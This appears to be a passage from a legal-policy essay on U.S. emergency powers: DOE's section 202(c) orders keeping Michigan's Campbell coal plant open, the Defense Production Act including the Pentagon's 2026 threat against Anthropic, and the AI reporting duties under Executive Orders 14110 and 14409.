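DOE's evidence did not persuade the court. Wright had relied on a report by the body that sets the grid's reliability standards, but the same report found that MISO had enough resources for normal summer peaks, and DOE had acknowledged that MISO had bought enough capacity. DOE later argued that most regions would face unacceptable risks within five years. The court found this even weaker, because states and grid operators deal with such risks through routine planning. The court did not require a disaster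 to be close, so a nuclear plant likely to fail in three years could qualify if repairs had to start now and the state would not act.

Unlike the National Emergencies Act, section 202(c) lists the causes of an emergency and ties them to the electricity supply, so the judges could test the secretary's claim against the facts. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) also cites *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision that requires judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading.

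The ruling did not close the plant because the court struck down only the first order, which had expired more than a year earlier, and DOE had since issued five more. On October 26, DOE asked the panel or the full court to rehear the case. Thirteen states, led by West Virginia, supported the request a week later, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *People of the State of Michigan v. U.S. Department of Energy*. Wright then signed the seventh order while the request was pending. Michigan and the environmental groups filed their opposition by November 18 (Mehta, 2026, *Michigan Urges DC Circ. To Reject DOE Coal Plan Rehearing*).

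CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* describes the seventh order as defiance. That description fits the court's reasoning, under which the renewals also seem unlawful. It is less clear that the order legally defied the court, because the judgment concerned a different order and an appeals ruling does not normally take formal effect while a timely rehearing request is pending.

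Wright says that keeping coal plants such as Campbell available "has prevented blackouts and likely saved lives". The environmental groups say there is no evidence that Campbell has ever prevented an outage. Even if Campbell helped last winter, that would not justify the first order, which Wright based on the risk of shortages in the summer of 2025.

### The energy emergency of January 2025

President Trump had declared a national energy emergency in Executive Order 14156 on January 20, 2025, four months before the first Campbell order, but Wright did not need that declaration to act. Section 202(c) requires only the secretary's own determination that an emergency exists, and DOE had used the power for decades without a declared national energy emergency. If Congress ended the national emergency, the Campbell orders would keep the same legal basis.

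In a second order, Executive Order 14262 of April 2025, the president told DOE to develop a method for keeping critical power plants open. The order cited the energy emergency as a reason, but a president can give a cabinet secretary such an instruction with or without an emergency, provided the secretary has the legal power to carry it out.

Some other powers did require an emergency declaration. One was the Defense Production Act (DPA) waiver that Trump activated through the energy emergency. Another was the military construction law he had used for the border wall in 2019, which Executive Order 14156 made available again, this time for energy infrastructure.

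| Action | Did it need the January 2025 declaration? |
|---|---|
| Section 202(c) orders, including Campbell | No, the energy secretary makes the determination |
| Telling DOE to keep critical plants open (Executive Order 14262) | No, this is an instruction to a subordinate |
| Waiving DPA limits on investment in industry | Yes, or another national emergency declaration |
| Using the military construction law for energy infrastructure | Yes, or another national emergency declaration |

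The declaration also had a political use, because it directed agencies to look for every emergency power they already had. Ted Kelly, a lawyer for the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the groups that sued, told Grist, "You can say there's an 'energy emergency' as much as you want." He added that what the government can do depends on the facts and the law.

### Nuclear licenses

Congress chose a different arrangement for nuclear power. Under section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 (42 U.S.C. § 2138), emergency powers become available only when Congress, not the president, declares a war or a national emergency. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, may then suspend any license if it judges this necessary for "the common defense and security". It may also take back nuclear material or order a licensed plant to operate, and the government must compensate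 the owner for any damage.

The president's only formal role is to sign or veto the declaration. Once Congress has acted, the regulator that issued the licenses decides whether to suspend them. Congress last declared war in 1942, so the NRC has probably never used section 108. Its ordinary powers let it deal with an unsafe reactor without waiting for Congress.

This arrangement protects the NRC less than it did before June 2026, when the Supreme Court struck down the Federal Trade Commission's removal protection. The NRC's commissioners have a similar protection, which is now in doubt. If the president can dismiss them at will, he or she could replace commissioners who refused to suspend a license during a declared emergency. The president would still need Congress to begin the emergency under section 108.

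### Who declares, who acts and when it ends

| Provision | Who declares the emergency | Who acts | When the power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Act, section 706(c): radio | President | President | When the president chooses |
| Communications Act, section 706(d): wires | President, for war or a threat of war | President | Six months after the war or threat ends |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Energy secretary | Energy secretary | Orders are "temporary"; 90 days, renewable, if they conflict with environmental law |
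| Atomic Energy Act, section 108 | Congress | NRC | When the emergency Congress declared ends |

The time limit did little at Campbell, although it looks like the easiest safeguard to write. The official who declared the emergency also decided whether it continued, and issued another order each time the 90 days ran out. The courts could not keep up, as the challengers waited almost 14 months for a ruling on a three-month order. A time limit works much better when somebody else has to approve the renewal.

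Changing who declares the emergency is a stronger protection because it can prevent the first order, but it can also delay action. Under section 108, the NRC must wait for Congress even if the case for suspending licenses is obvious. Leaving the action to the regulator is faster and keeps the decision with people who know the industry, but it works only if they can refuse the president.

The definition of an emergency also matters. The challengers won the Campbell case because the court read "emergency" narrowly and DOE's facts did not fit. Section 706(c) lets a president proclaim a "national emergency" but does not define the term, so a court would have much less basis for ruling that the facts do not qualify.

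Two bills in Congress would restrict DOE's power under section 202(c). According to the Congressional Research Service, S. 4337 would let DOE delay a plant's retirement only when the grid operator asks and there is no other way to meet the emergency. MISO had not asked for the first Campbell order, so DOE could not have issued it under that rule. H.R. 7977 would limit every order to 90 days and confine the power to emergencies that already exist or will occur within six months. The 90-day limit would have made little difference at Campbell unless it also prevented renewals. The six-month limit would have excluded DOE's argument about risks five years away, though Wright could still have cited the coming summer.

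## The Defense Production Act as a power to command companies

Section 202(c) lets the energy secretary override decisions about one industry. The DPA covers almost any industry, but it gives the president power over companies, not regulators. A regulator loses control when a company it supervises receives a federal order, subsidy or legal immunity that conflicts with the regulator's decisions.

Congress passed the act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began, with seven titles. Four of them let the president requisition property, cap prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control consumer and real estate loans. Congress let all four expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The current act therefore gives a president no power to seize an AI company's servers or the files that contain its models. Titles I, III and VII survive, and presidents of both parties have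 used the act for purposes as different as expanding missile production and speeding up deliveries of baby formula. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) calls the act "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention".

### Priority orders and allocation

Title I contains two powers. The first is the *priority order*, which puts a federal contract ahead of a company's other work. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a contract rated "DX" goes ahead of one rated "DO", both go ahead of unrated business, and suppliers must pass the rating down to their own subcontractors. The government still pays for what it gets. A company that willfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, and its managers can go to prison for up to a year.

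Under the regulations, a supplier may refuse a rated order for a product it does not supply, or one from a buyer who will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". These exceptions drew little attention while most rated orders were for things like aircraft parts, but they affect whether the government can use Title I to change an AI model.

The second power, *allocation*, lets the president decide who receives materials, services and facilities. Presidents have rarely used it since the Korean War. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used it to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval.

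To use Title I, the president must judge that the action is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The statute requires two further findings only for controls on the general distribution of a material in the civilian market: that the material is scarce and critical, and that the government cannot meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting that market. The Congressional Research Service presents these findings as conditions on Title I as a whole, but an ordinary priority order for the Pentagon needs only the first judgment, which courts would be slow to question.

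A priority order does not repeal any regulator's safety rules, so a vaccine maker with a rated contract still needs the FDA's permission to sell the vaccine. The difficult case is when a regulator has told a company to stop and the president has told it to deliver.

### Immunity for those who obey

Section 707 makes it much easier for the company to obey the president, because nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" for an act that results directly or indirectly from complying with a DPA rule or order. This protection holds even if a court later finds the order invalid, much as section 202(c) protects a power plant owner from environmental claims.

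Courts have read section 707 fairly generously. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court applied it to an aircraft maker that had delivered airliners late because military work for the Vietnam War came first, even though the government had often set those priorities informally. But in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the section provides immunity, not reimbursement, so a company that settles a lawsuit instead of relying on the defense cannot recover the money from the government.

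A regulator that relies mainly on fines would have little leverage over anything a company did to comply with a DPA order. It might still revoke a license or ask a judge for an injunction, since neither is obviously a penalty, but a company could argue that losing a license is a penalty harsher than any fine. A developer under a DPA order might therefore ignore a halt ordered by the model board without risking a fine.

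Section 709 lets the executive write DPA rules quickly. It exempts them from the rulemaking sections of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which normally require an agency to publish a proposal and answer comments. The DPA has its own 30-day comment period, but the government can waive it in urgent circumstances. FEMA's mask rule took effect without a comment period. The exemption does not mention the APA's separate chapter on judicial review, so companies can still challenge DPA rules in court.

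### Money under Title III

To use section 303, the main subsidy provision in Title III, the president must make a written determination and notify Congress. Actions costing more than $50 million in total for one shortage also need an act of Congress.

The president can waive these conditions during a declared national emergency, or after finding that a shortage would severely impair national defense. On April 20, 2026, President Trump waived them for coal, oil, natural gas, grid equipment and large energy projects. He referred to the energy emergency of January 2025 but made the findings and waivers in the new determinations, according to Mondaq's *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action*.

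The Department of Energy then began spending from a $1 billion fund that Congress created in 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes a $42 million grant in October toward the Constitution Pipeline, which would carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. New York officials had opposed the pipeline for years, and in 2016 the state refused it a water-quality certificate. The grant came two weeks before the midterm elections, and the local Republican congressman, who was in a close race, joined the energy secretary to announce it. Other money went to 13 coal-fired plants and a coal export terminal in California.

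A subsidy cannot replace a missing state permit, but it puts pressure on the regulator, because officials who refuse the permit are then blocking a project that the president has formally declared essential to national defense. The same pressure would work on an AI board, which would find it harder to halt a training run in a data center that the government had paid for as a defense project.

H.R. 7688, the House bill to renew the DPA, would move the section 303 determination from the president to a member of an interagency committee. The change would add little independence, since the committee's members are senior officials whom the president can dismiss. The bill would also drop the requirement for an act of Congress above the spending threshold.

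### The meatpacking order of April 2020

In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 spread quickly through American slaughterhouses, where employees stand close together on fast production lines. On April 12, Smithfield Foods announced it would close a large pork plant in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, after the governor and mayor asked it to shut for two weeks. Ten days later, Tyson Foods suspended work at its plant in Waterloo, Iowa, after local officials pressed it to. Public health is mainly a state responsibility, and state and local health authorities can usually close a workplace where disease is spreading.

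On April 28, President Trump signed Executive Order 13917. He found that meat and poultry met the DPA's test for scarce and critical materials, and gave Agriculture Secretary Sonny Perdue the president's Title I powers over the food supply. He told Perdue to ensure that processors kept operating in line with guidance the CDC and OSHA had issued two days earlier. Trump complained in the order that some states' actions had closed whole plants and might conflict with that guidance.

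The executive order contained no command to any company and did not cancel any health department's closure order, although newspapers widely reported that Trump had ordered the plants to stay open. Perdue did not use his new powers to issue priority orders or regulations. Instead, in early May he wrote to governors and meat companies, urging closed plants to reopen and asking for their plans. Many of the large plants soon reopened.

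So nobody found out whether a DPA order would have overridden a county health officer. Federal law prevails over state law when the two truly conflict, but Title I deals with the order in which companies perform contracts. A court could reasonably have decided that the DPA requires a company to fill its rated contracts first once it is allowed to open, but lets health officials decide whether it may open. Perdue avoided the issue in his letters. They made closure politically difficult, which was enough to get the administration most of what it wanted.

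In October 2021, a House select subcommittee on COVID-19 reported that at least 59,000 employees of five large meat companies had caught the virus in the first year of the pandemic, and at least 269 had died. These figures include infections from before Trump signed the executive order and cases at plants that never closed, so they do not measure the order's effect. Nobody knows how many people would have fallen ill if health departments had kept more plants shut.

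The subcommittee's second report, in May 2022, found that Tyson's lawyers had drafted a proposed executive order and that the industry had passed it to the Agriculture Department about a week before Trump signed his own. The companies wanted protection from state closures and from lawsuits, but they got less protection from lawsuits than they had hoped. When families of employees who had died after working at Waterloo sued, Tyson argued that the case belonged in federal court because the company had been acting under federal direction. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021) and sent the case back to Iowa's courts.

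### The munitions agreements of June 2026

Competing manufacturers that meet to divide up work or discuss capacity risk breaking antitrust law, which the Justice Department and the FTC enforce. Section 708 of the DPA gives them a defense if they act under a *voluntary agreement* with the government. Before companies can negotiate one, the president, or an official acting for the president, must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. The defense covers federal and state antitrust claims over what companies do to carry out the agreement. The companies have to prove that they stayed within the agreement, and the defense fails if they acted in order to break antitrust law.

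Trump's memorandum of June 2026 on missiles and other munitions relied on this section. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official in charge of the plan, had worked on it since about September 2025. He wanted rival companies to advise the government together on what he called "nasty issues in the supply chain or industrial base", according to CBS News. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* describes the plan as permitting cooperation that regulators might otherwise consider anticompetitive.

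The evidence for a shortage was fairly strong. In April, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the United States might have used more than half its stock of four critical munitions against Iran. Yet Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was about to receive the new authority, called the idea of a crisis "a manufactured story" and the stockpiles "great" two days before the White House released the memorandum. His comments did not strictly contradict Trump's finding, which concerned the industry's capacity to make more weapons. But the president does not have to defend a DPA finding against challenge before it takes effect.

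Antitrust officials still have a role. Before an agreement takes effect, the attorney general must consult the FTC's chair and find in writing that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve its purpose. Government officials must also attend the companies' meetings. This is a better design than an outright override, because the enforcement agencies see the agreement first. But the FTC only advises, and the president can dismiss the attorney general at will and, since June 2026, FTC commissioners too.

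AI developers could use the same section to coordinate safety tests or a pause in training without fear of an antitrust suit. Such an agreement might be useful if no regulator exists, but companies might also cite it as a reason for an existing regulator not to intervene.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In early 2026, the Pentagon was already using Claude, the American company Anthropic's AI model, and wanted the right to use it for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance inside the United States and for lethal autonomous weapons, according to *Трамп допустил использование госконтроля над разработчиками ИИ*, a report from the Russian state news agency TASS. In the last week of February, the Pentagon set a deadline and threatened that, if Anthropic refused, it would end its business with the company, label it a supply-chain risk or use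 the DPA to force it to comply.

Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the last two threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* reports that Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. In March the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts defense contractors' use of its products. The government had developed that label mainly to counter foreign sabotage.

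Anthropic sued the same month. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures at the end of March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different statute. Neither court ruled on what the DPA allows, because the Pentagon never issued a DPA order.

Whether the government could have used the Act to compel Anthropic depends on what it would have ordered. Ordering Anthropic to deliver its existing Claude service faster would have been an ordinary use of Title I, but pointless, because the Pentagon already had access to Claude and objected to the conditions that came with it.

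If the order had demanded the same model without the two contractual limits, the government could have argued that Title I lets the president require "acceptance and performance" of any contract he judges necessary for defense. It could have added that a steel company cannot refuse a rated order because it dislikes what the army will build. Removing a promise from a contract also takes no engineering. Anthropic could have answered that the Commerce Department's regulations allowed it to refuse because its limits on use were part of its regularly established terms. The government might then have said that "terms of sale or payment" in those regulations means price and credit. If that argument failed, the Commerce Department could have used section 709 to rewrite the regulation quickly. Anthropic would then have had to rely on the statute alone, which is much less specific about grounds for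 refusal.

A demand for a modified model is harder to defend. Developers train models like Claude to refuse certain requests, so removing the refusals can require more training and testing. Anthropic would have had to build a product it had never sold, and the regulations let a supplier decline an order for an item it does not supply. Business Today notes that the government has traditionally used the DPA to influence production and supply chains, and that forcing a company to remove safety guardrails would almost certainly lead to a major court fight.

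The government could have pointed to Title I, which lets the president allocate services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary, and to the act's definition of services, which includes work on developing technology. But the Supreme Court refused to read a power to impose tariffs into IEEPA's broad wording, and it would probably be just as reluctant to read a power to redesign software into a law about priorities and allocation. Anthropic could also have argued that decisions about what Claude will and will not write are protected speech. The government therefore had a plausible case for removing the contractual limits but a weak one for forcing Anthropic to retrain its model.

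No regulator had approved Anthropic's two limits, so the Pentagon had only the company to overrule. If the model board had required similar safeguards in Anthropic's license, an order to remove them would have created a conflict between a federal contract and a federal license. Section 707 would then have given the company a reason to follow the contract, at least if fines were the board's main sanction.

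### Trump's claim that existing law is enough

Trump has not ruled out using the DPA against AI developers. Asked about it in June 2026, he said he had the authority and would consider it but was not sure he would need to, according to TASS. He thought the companies were behaving responsibly and praised Amodei's quick response to a separate dispute that month over foreign access to Anthropic's newest models.

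In September, Amodei called for slower AI development, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. Acharya and Jackson report in *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* that Trump answered on September 14 that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also claimed that his administration had already stopped Amodei from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) mentions the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a risk and a temporary ban on one of its advanced models. Neither step relied on the DPA.

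In his post, Trump did not identify the statutes he had in mind. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) links his claim to the DPA and existing national security laws, and cites experts who warn that nobody has tested such tools on the most advanced AI models.

Congress designed the DPA to increase production, which makes it an awkward tool for stopping a dangerous model. Title I gives the president no express power to halt a training run, but a president could try to do so indirectly by filling a company's data centers with priority-rated government work or allocating its chips to somebody else. A broad allocation of chips would require a finding that they were scarce and critical, and a judge might question the use of a supply law to prevent production. Officials could at least use Section 705, which lets the government demand information from companies,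 to learn what a developer was doing.

The model board's power to order a halt would fill this gap. Even a capable president gets no more power from a statute than it grants, which weakens Trump's argument that a capable president makes such an institution unnecessary.

### When the act expires

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), a draft of the autumn's stopgap funding bill, moved the DPA's expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 and the House passed it 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and Trump signed it on September 2. Phillips also gives December as the expiry date.

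At the start of December, Congress had not extended the act further. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* said another stopgap appeared inevitable, and the White House suggested one that would run through March 31, 2027. But some Democrats wanted to use the deadline to restrict money for the war against Iran, and IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline* reported on December 1 that the parties had reached no agreement. A new funding law would keep the DPA in force only if Congress again included a clause extending it.

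Longer renewals have stalled. H.R. 7688 would extend the act to September 30, 2031, but in August it still had no companion bill in the Senate. Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would add the same extension to the annual defense bill. The House passed its version of that bill in July, but the Senate failed to bring its own to the floor, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January, so a short extension would let them negotiate the act's limits from a stronger position.

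If the DPA lapsed, the president could no longer issue priority orders, make Title III awards or demand information. But sections 707 and 708 have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service. Munitions makers could therefore keep their antitrust defense, and companies would keep their immunity for obeying DPA orders.

The Pentagon would still have some power to compel companies if the Defense Production Act lapsed. When the act lapsed during the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, President George H. W. Bush relied partly on an older power in the Selective Service Act. It lets the president place compulsory orders for military supplies and take over a plant whose owner refuses to fill them. That power covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized for the armed forces. The phrase dates from the 1940s and may not include access to an AI model running on a company's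 own servers.

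## The 2023 order that made AI developers report to the government

The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the DPA against Anthropic, but the government had already used the act to require reports from AI developers. Section 4.2 of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, specified what the Commerce Department was to make them report.

### Who had to report, and what

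Section 4.2 covered companies developing a *dual-use foundation model* or showing that they intended to. The term meant a large, general-purpose model that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses.

Under the text in the Federal Register (2023), these companies had to keep the government informed about:

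- their current and planned training of such models, including how they protected the training from interference;
- who owned and held each model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its output, and how the company guarded them;
- the results of *red-team tests*, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department, to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run of a model's ability to assist with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The order did not require them to run these tests.

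The order also required any company, organization or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report the cluster's location and computing power.

Section 4.2 did not require anyone to get the government's permission. A developer whose tests found something alarming had to report it, but could still finish training the model and release it.

### Comparing a training run with the threshold

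Deciding whether a model poses a "serious risk" takes judgment, so the order set computing thresholds to apply until Commerce wrote its own technical conditions. A company had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). An operation is a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order also covered computing clusters whose machines were in a single data center, had network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could together perform a theoretical 10²⁰ operations per second.

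Suppose a company trains a model with 1 trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per weight to run the model. The learning step that follows takes about twice as much work. That makes roughly six operations per weight per token:

6 × 10¹² weights × (2 × 10¹³) tokens = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

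This run is 20 percent over the threshold, so the company would have had to report it. With 15 trillion tokens, the total would be 9 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold. Some engineers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which would halve the first run's total to 6 × 10²⁵, and the company would not have had to report it. The Commerce Department addressed this in a 2024 proposed rule by counting them as two operations.

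The cluster limit fits the training threshold fairly well. At 10²⁰ operations per second, a cluster would take about 12 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Real training runs use well under the theoretical maximum, and at 40 percent of it, the cluster would take about a month.

*Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024) objected to using computing thresholds. The measure is crude, because better training methods can make a smaller model just as dangerous. But a company can calculate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. The order also required the commerce secretary to keep the thresholds up to date. In September 2024, Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded them.

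### What section 705 allows

The legal basis was section 705 of the DPA, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. It lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. The information must be "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" for enforcing or administering the DPA. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this power includes gathering information for studies of the *industrial base*, meaning the industries that supply the country's defense.

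Anyone who willfully refuses to answer faces the same maximum penalties as someone who disobeys a priority order. The fine is trivial for a company that can afford such a training run, but the prison term would presumably matter to its executives.

Section 705 also requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they use the power, and to make sure that no federal agency already has adequate data. If a company asks for confidentiality, officials may not disclose its answers unless the president determines that secrecy would harm national defense.

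The wording of section 705 extends the government's power to demand information for two years after the DPA ends. But the DPA's general expiry clause also covers section 705, so a company that received a demand after the DPA lapsed would have a good argument for ignoring it.

Before 2023, Commerce had mostly used section 705 for surveys of particular defense-related industries. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, sends a questionnaire and writes an assessment based on the answers. Commerce had last assessed the AI industry in 1994, according to Bullock and colleagues.

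### Does it cover continuing safety reports?

No court decided whether section 705 supported Biden's order. BIS gave its fullest argument in the proposed rule of September 2024, and Bullock and colleagues had already answered several of the critics. Mehra (2025) raised the most detailed objections in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University.

BIS's argument began with the president's discretion to decide what information he needs. Section 705 does not require an emergency, so one objection from opponents fails. Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian-leaning group, said in *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024) that AI "is a reality, not an emergency".

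Mehra's objection is better. She argues that the president's discretion extends only to information that helps administer the DPA, and that the act's purpose is to secure supplies for national defense. She relies on *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, in which a federal appeals court looked for a clear connection between an executive order and the purposes of the procurement law behind it. Defenders of the AI order can accept that test, and the dispute is then whether reports on AI safety have the necessary connection to defense.

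BIS argued that they do, because the defense industry increasingly depends on AI. Makers of aircraft, tanks and missile launchers use AI models to make their equipment more maneuverable and accurate, and cybersecurity firms use them to detect attacks. The government therefore needs to know which American companies can build the most capable models.

Section 4.2 of the executive order refers expressly to national defense and critical infrastructure. Mehra objects that the order rested on vague concerns about discrimination, lost jobs and the labeling of AI-generated content, which have little to do with defense, but those concerns appear only in other parts of the order.

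Mehra also accepts that a president could use the DPA to make developers disclose security vulnerabilities that a foreign adversary might exploit. She would let the president require them to train their models to counter cyberattacks on defense networks. That goes further than Biden's order, which did not tell anyone how to train a model. She therefore seems to object more to Biden's reasons than to the reach of section 705.

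BIS also argued that a study of what the industry can supply has to cover safety testing and security, because the military cannot use a model that behaves unpredictably or that an enemy can manipulate. Critics answered that the DPA exists to increase production, not to restrict it. Mehra added that presidents had used it for shortages of tangible goods, whereas the AI market showed little sign of a shortage, having brought in more than $214 billion in the year after the order.

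Bullock and colleagues reply that safety testing is part of making any sophisticated product. In 2018, BIS used section 705 to survey the suppliers of the Air Force's C-17 transport plane, and more than ten pages of the survey covered their physical security and cybersecurity spending. Also, section 705 does not require a shortage, unlike the Title I controls on the civilian market.

This reply works well for reliability and theft, but less well for tests of whether a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon, because such help is a danger to the public rather than a defect in military equipment. BIS said it needed those test results to decide whether to invest in defenses. The DPA's definition of national defense includes homeland security, so the tests are probably connected closely enough to national defense.

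The legal argument was weakest in moving from a survey to permanent reporting. BIS said that AI required an "ongoing assessment". But Bullock and colleagues, who defend most of the order's legal basis, concede that earlier surveys recorded an industry's condition at a single point in time and that indefinite reporting was unusual. They also quote President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1992 that collecting such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of American businesses' owners and workers.

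Bush's remark has had less force since 2003, when Congress expressly authorized industry studies without limiting them to wartime. Section 705 also lets the president require "reports" and "the keeping of such records", which suggests the duty to report can last for some time. But a "study" normally ends, and officials must define its purpose in advance.

In its proposed rule, BIS made this problem worse by adding a catch-all category for any other information about a model's safety or about activities "that present concerns to U.S. national security". BIS listed this category among the order's requirements, but the order contains only the three listed above. A company could reasonably have argued that the demand had no defined scope.

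Mehra also thinks a court might have applied the *major questions doctrine*, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. She expected compliance to be expensive, though she had no cost figures. BIS estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on it. At $200 an hour, that would be $1 million, far less than the student loans that the Supreme Court stopped Biden from canceling. Even if BIS's estimate was ten times too low, the economic half of her argument is weak. A court would probably have upheld a survey, and quite possibly a repeated one, but might have struck out the catch-all questions.

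### From the first survey to the revocation

On January 26, 2024, two days before Biden's 90-day deadline for Commerce, BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024) reports that Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the survey at an event of the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued the same day for records on why the administration had relied on the DPA.

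BIS did not publish the survey as a proposal or invite comments first. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* notes that Commerce had collected initial responses from major AI developers and providers of computing power by the time it proposed the rule. The responses are confidential under section 705, so outsiders cannot judge whether they revealed a serious danger or changed any decision.

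The proposed rule, published on September 11, 2024, would have turned the survey into a regular system:

1. Four times a year, a company would notify BIS of any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any large cluster, that it planned for the next six months. A notice due on April 15 would cover plans up to October 15.
2. BIS would send the company detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
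3. If an answer was incomplete, the company would have 14 days to correct it. It would have seven days to answer any request for clarification.
4. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop.

BIS also raised the networking speed threshold in the definition of a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. It dropped the requirement that all the machines be in a single data center, so a company could no longer avoid reporting simply by splitting a cluster between two buildings. BIS left biological models to a separate survey.

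The public had until October 11 to comment. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked BIS to withdraw the rule, calling it an abuse of the DPA and a threat to confidential business information. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, wanted the rule to go further. Its *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* asked BIS to make companies disclose any unforeseen behavior by a model within a week of discovering it. Under the quarterly schedule, a company might not have reported such a discovery for months.

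BIS never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This ended the instruction to collect reports, but section 705 stayed in force. An older executive order on defense resources had already given BIS its survey power, so a later commerce secretary could send out a similar survey without Biden's order.

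The critics had a fair complaint about how Biden made the policy. His mandate bypassed Congress, which had not decided whether AI developers should report to anyone, and the first survey skipped the usual rulemaking procedure. But there was no AI regulator to bypass, and the policy itself was modest, since it left decisions about training and release to the companies.

The mandate was also easy to end because Congress had not legislated it. If Congress had written the same reporting duties into a statute for the model board, Trump would have needed another statute to repeal them. Even with such a statute, a president could have used section 705 to collect information through Commerce, and Commerce might have cited the section's confidentiality rule as a reason not to share the companies' answers with the board.

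### The voluntary order of June 2026

For more than a year, the Trump administration relied on agreements with individual companies. On May 5, 2026, it announced that several leading developers would voluntarily give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department testing office, access to new models before release, according to the consultancy EY.

Trump planned to sign a broader order on May 21 but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump had reportedly heard objections from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other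 trusted partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days instead.

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, with a limit of 30 days. The order's text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not cite the DPA or any other particular statute as its authority. The order directed several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government early access to it, and help choose the trusted partners who receive it next.

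| | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 | Executive Order 14409, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data | Those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold |
| What the developer provides | Reports | Access to the model itself |
| When | Repeatedly, including before training | For up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
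| Penalty for refusing | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both | None in the order |

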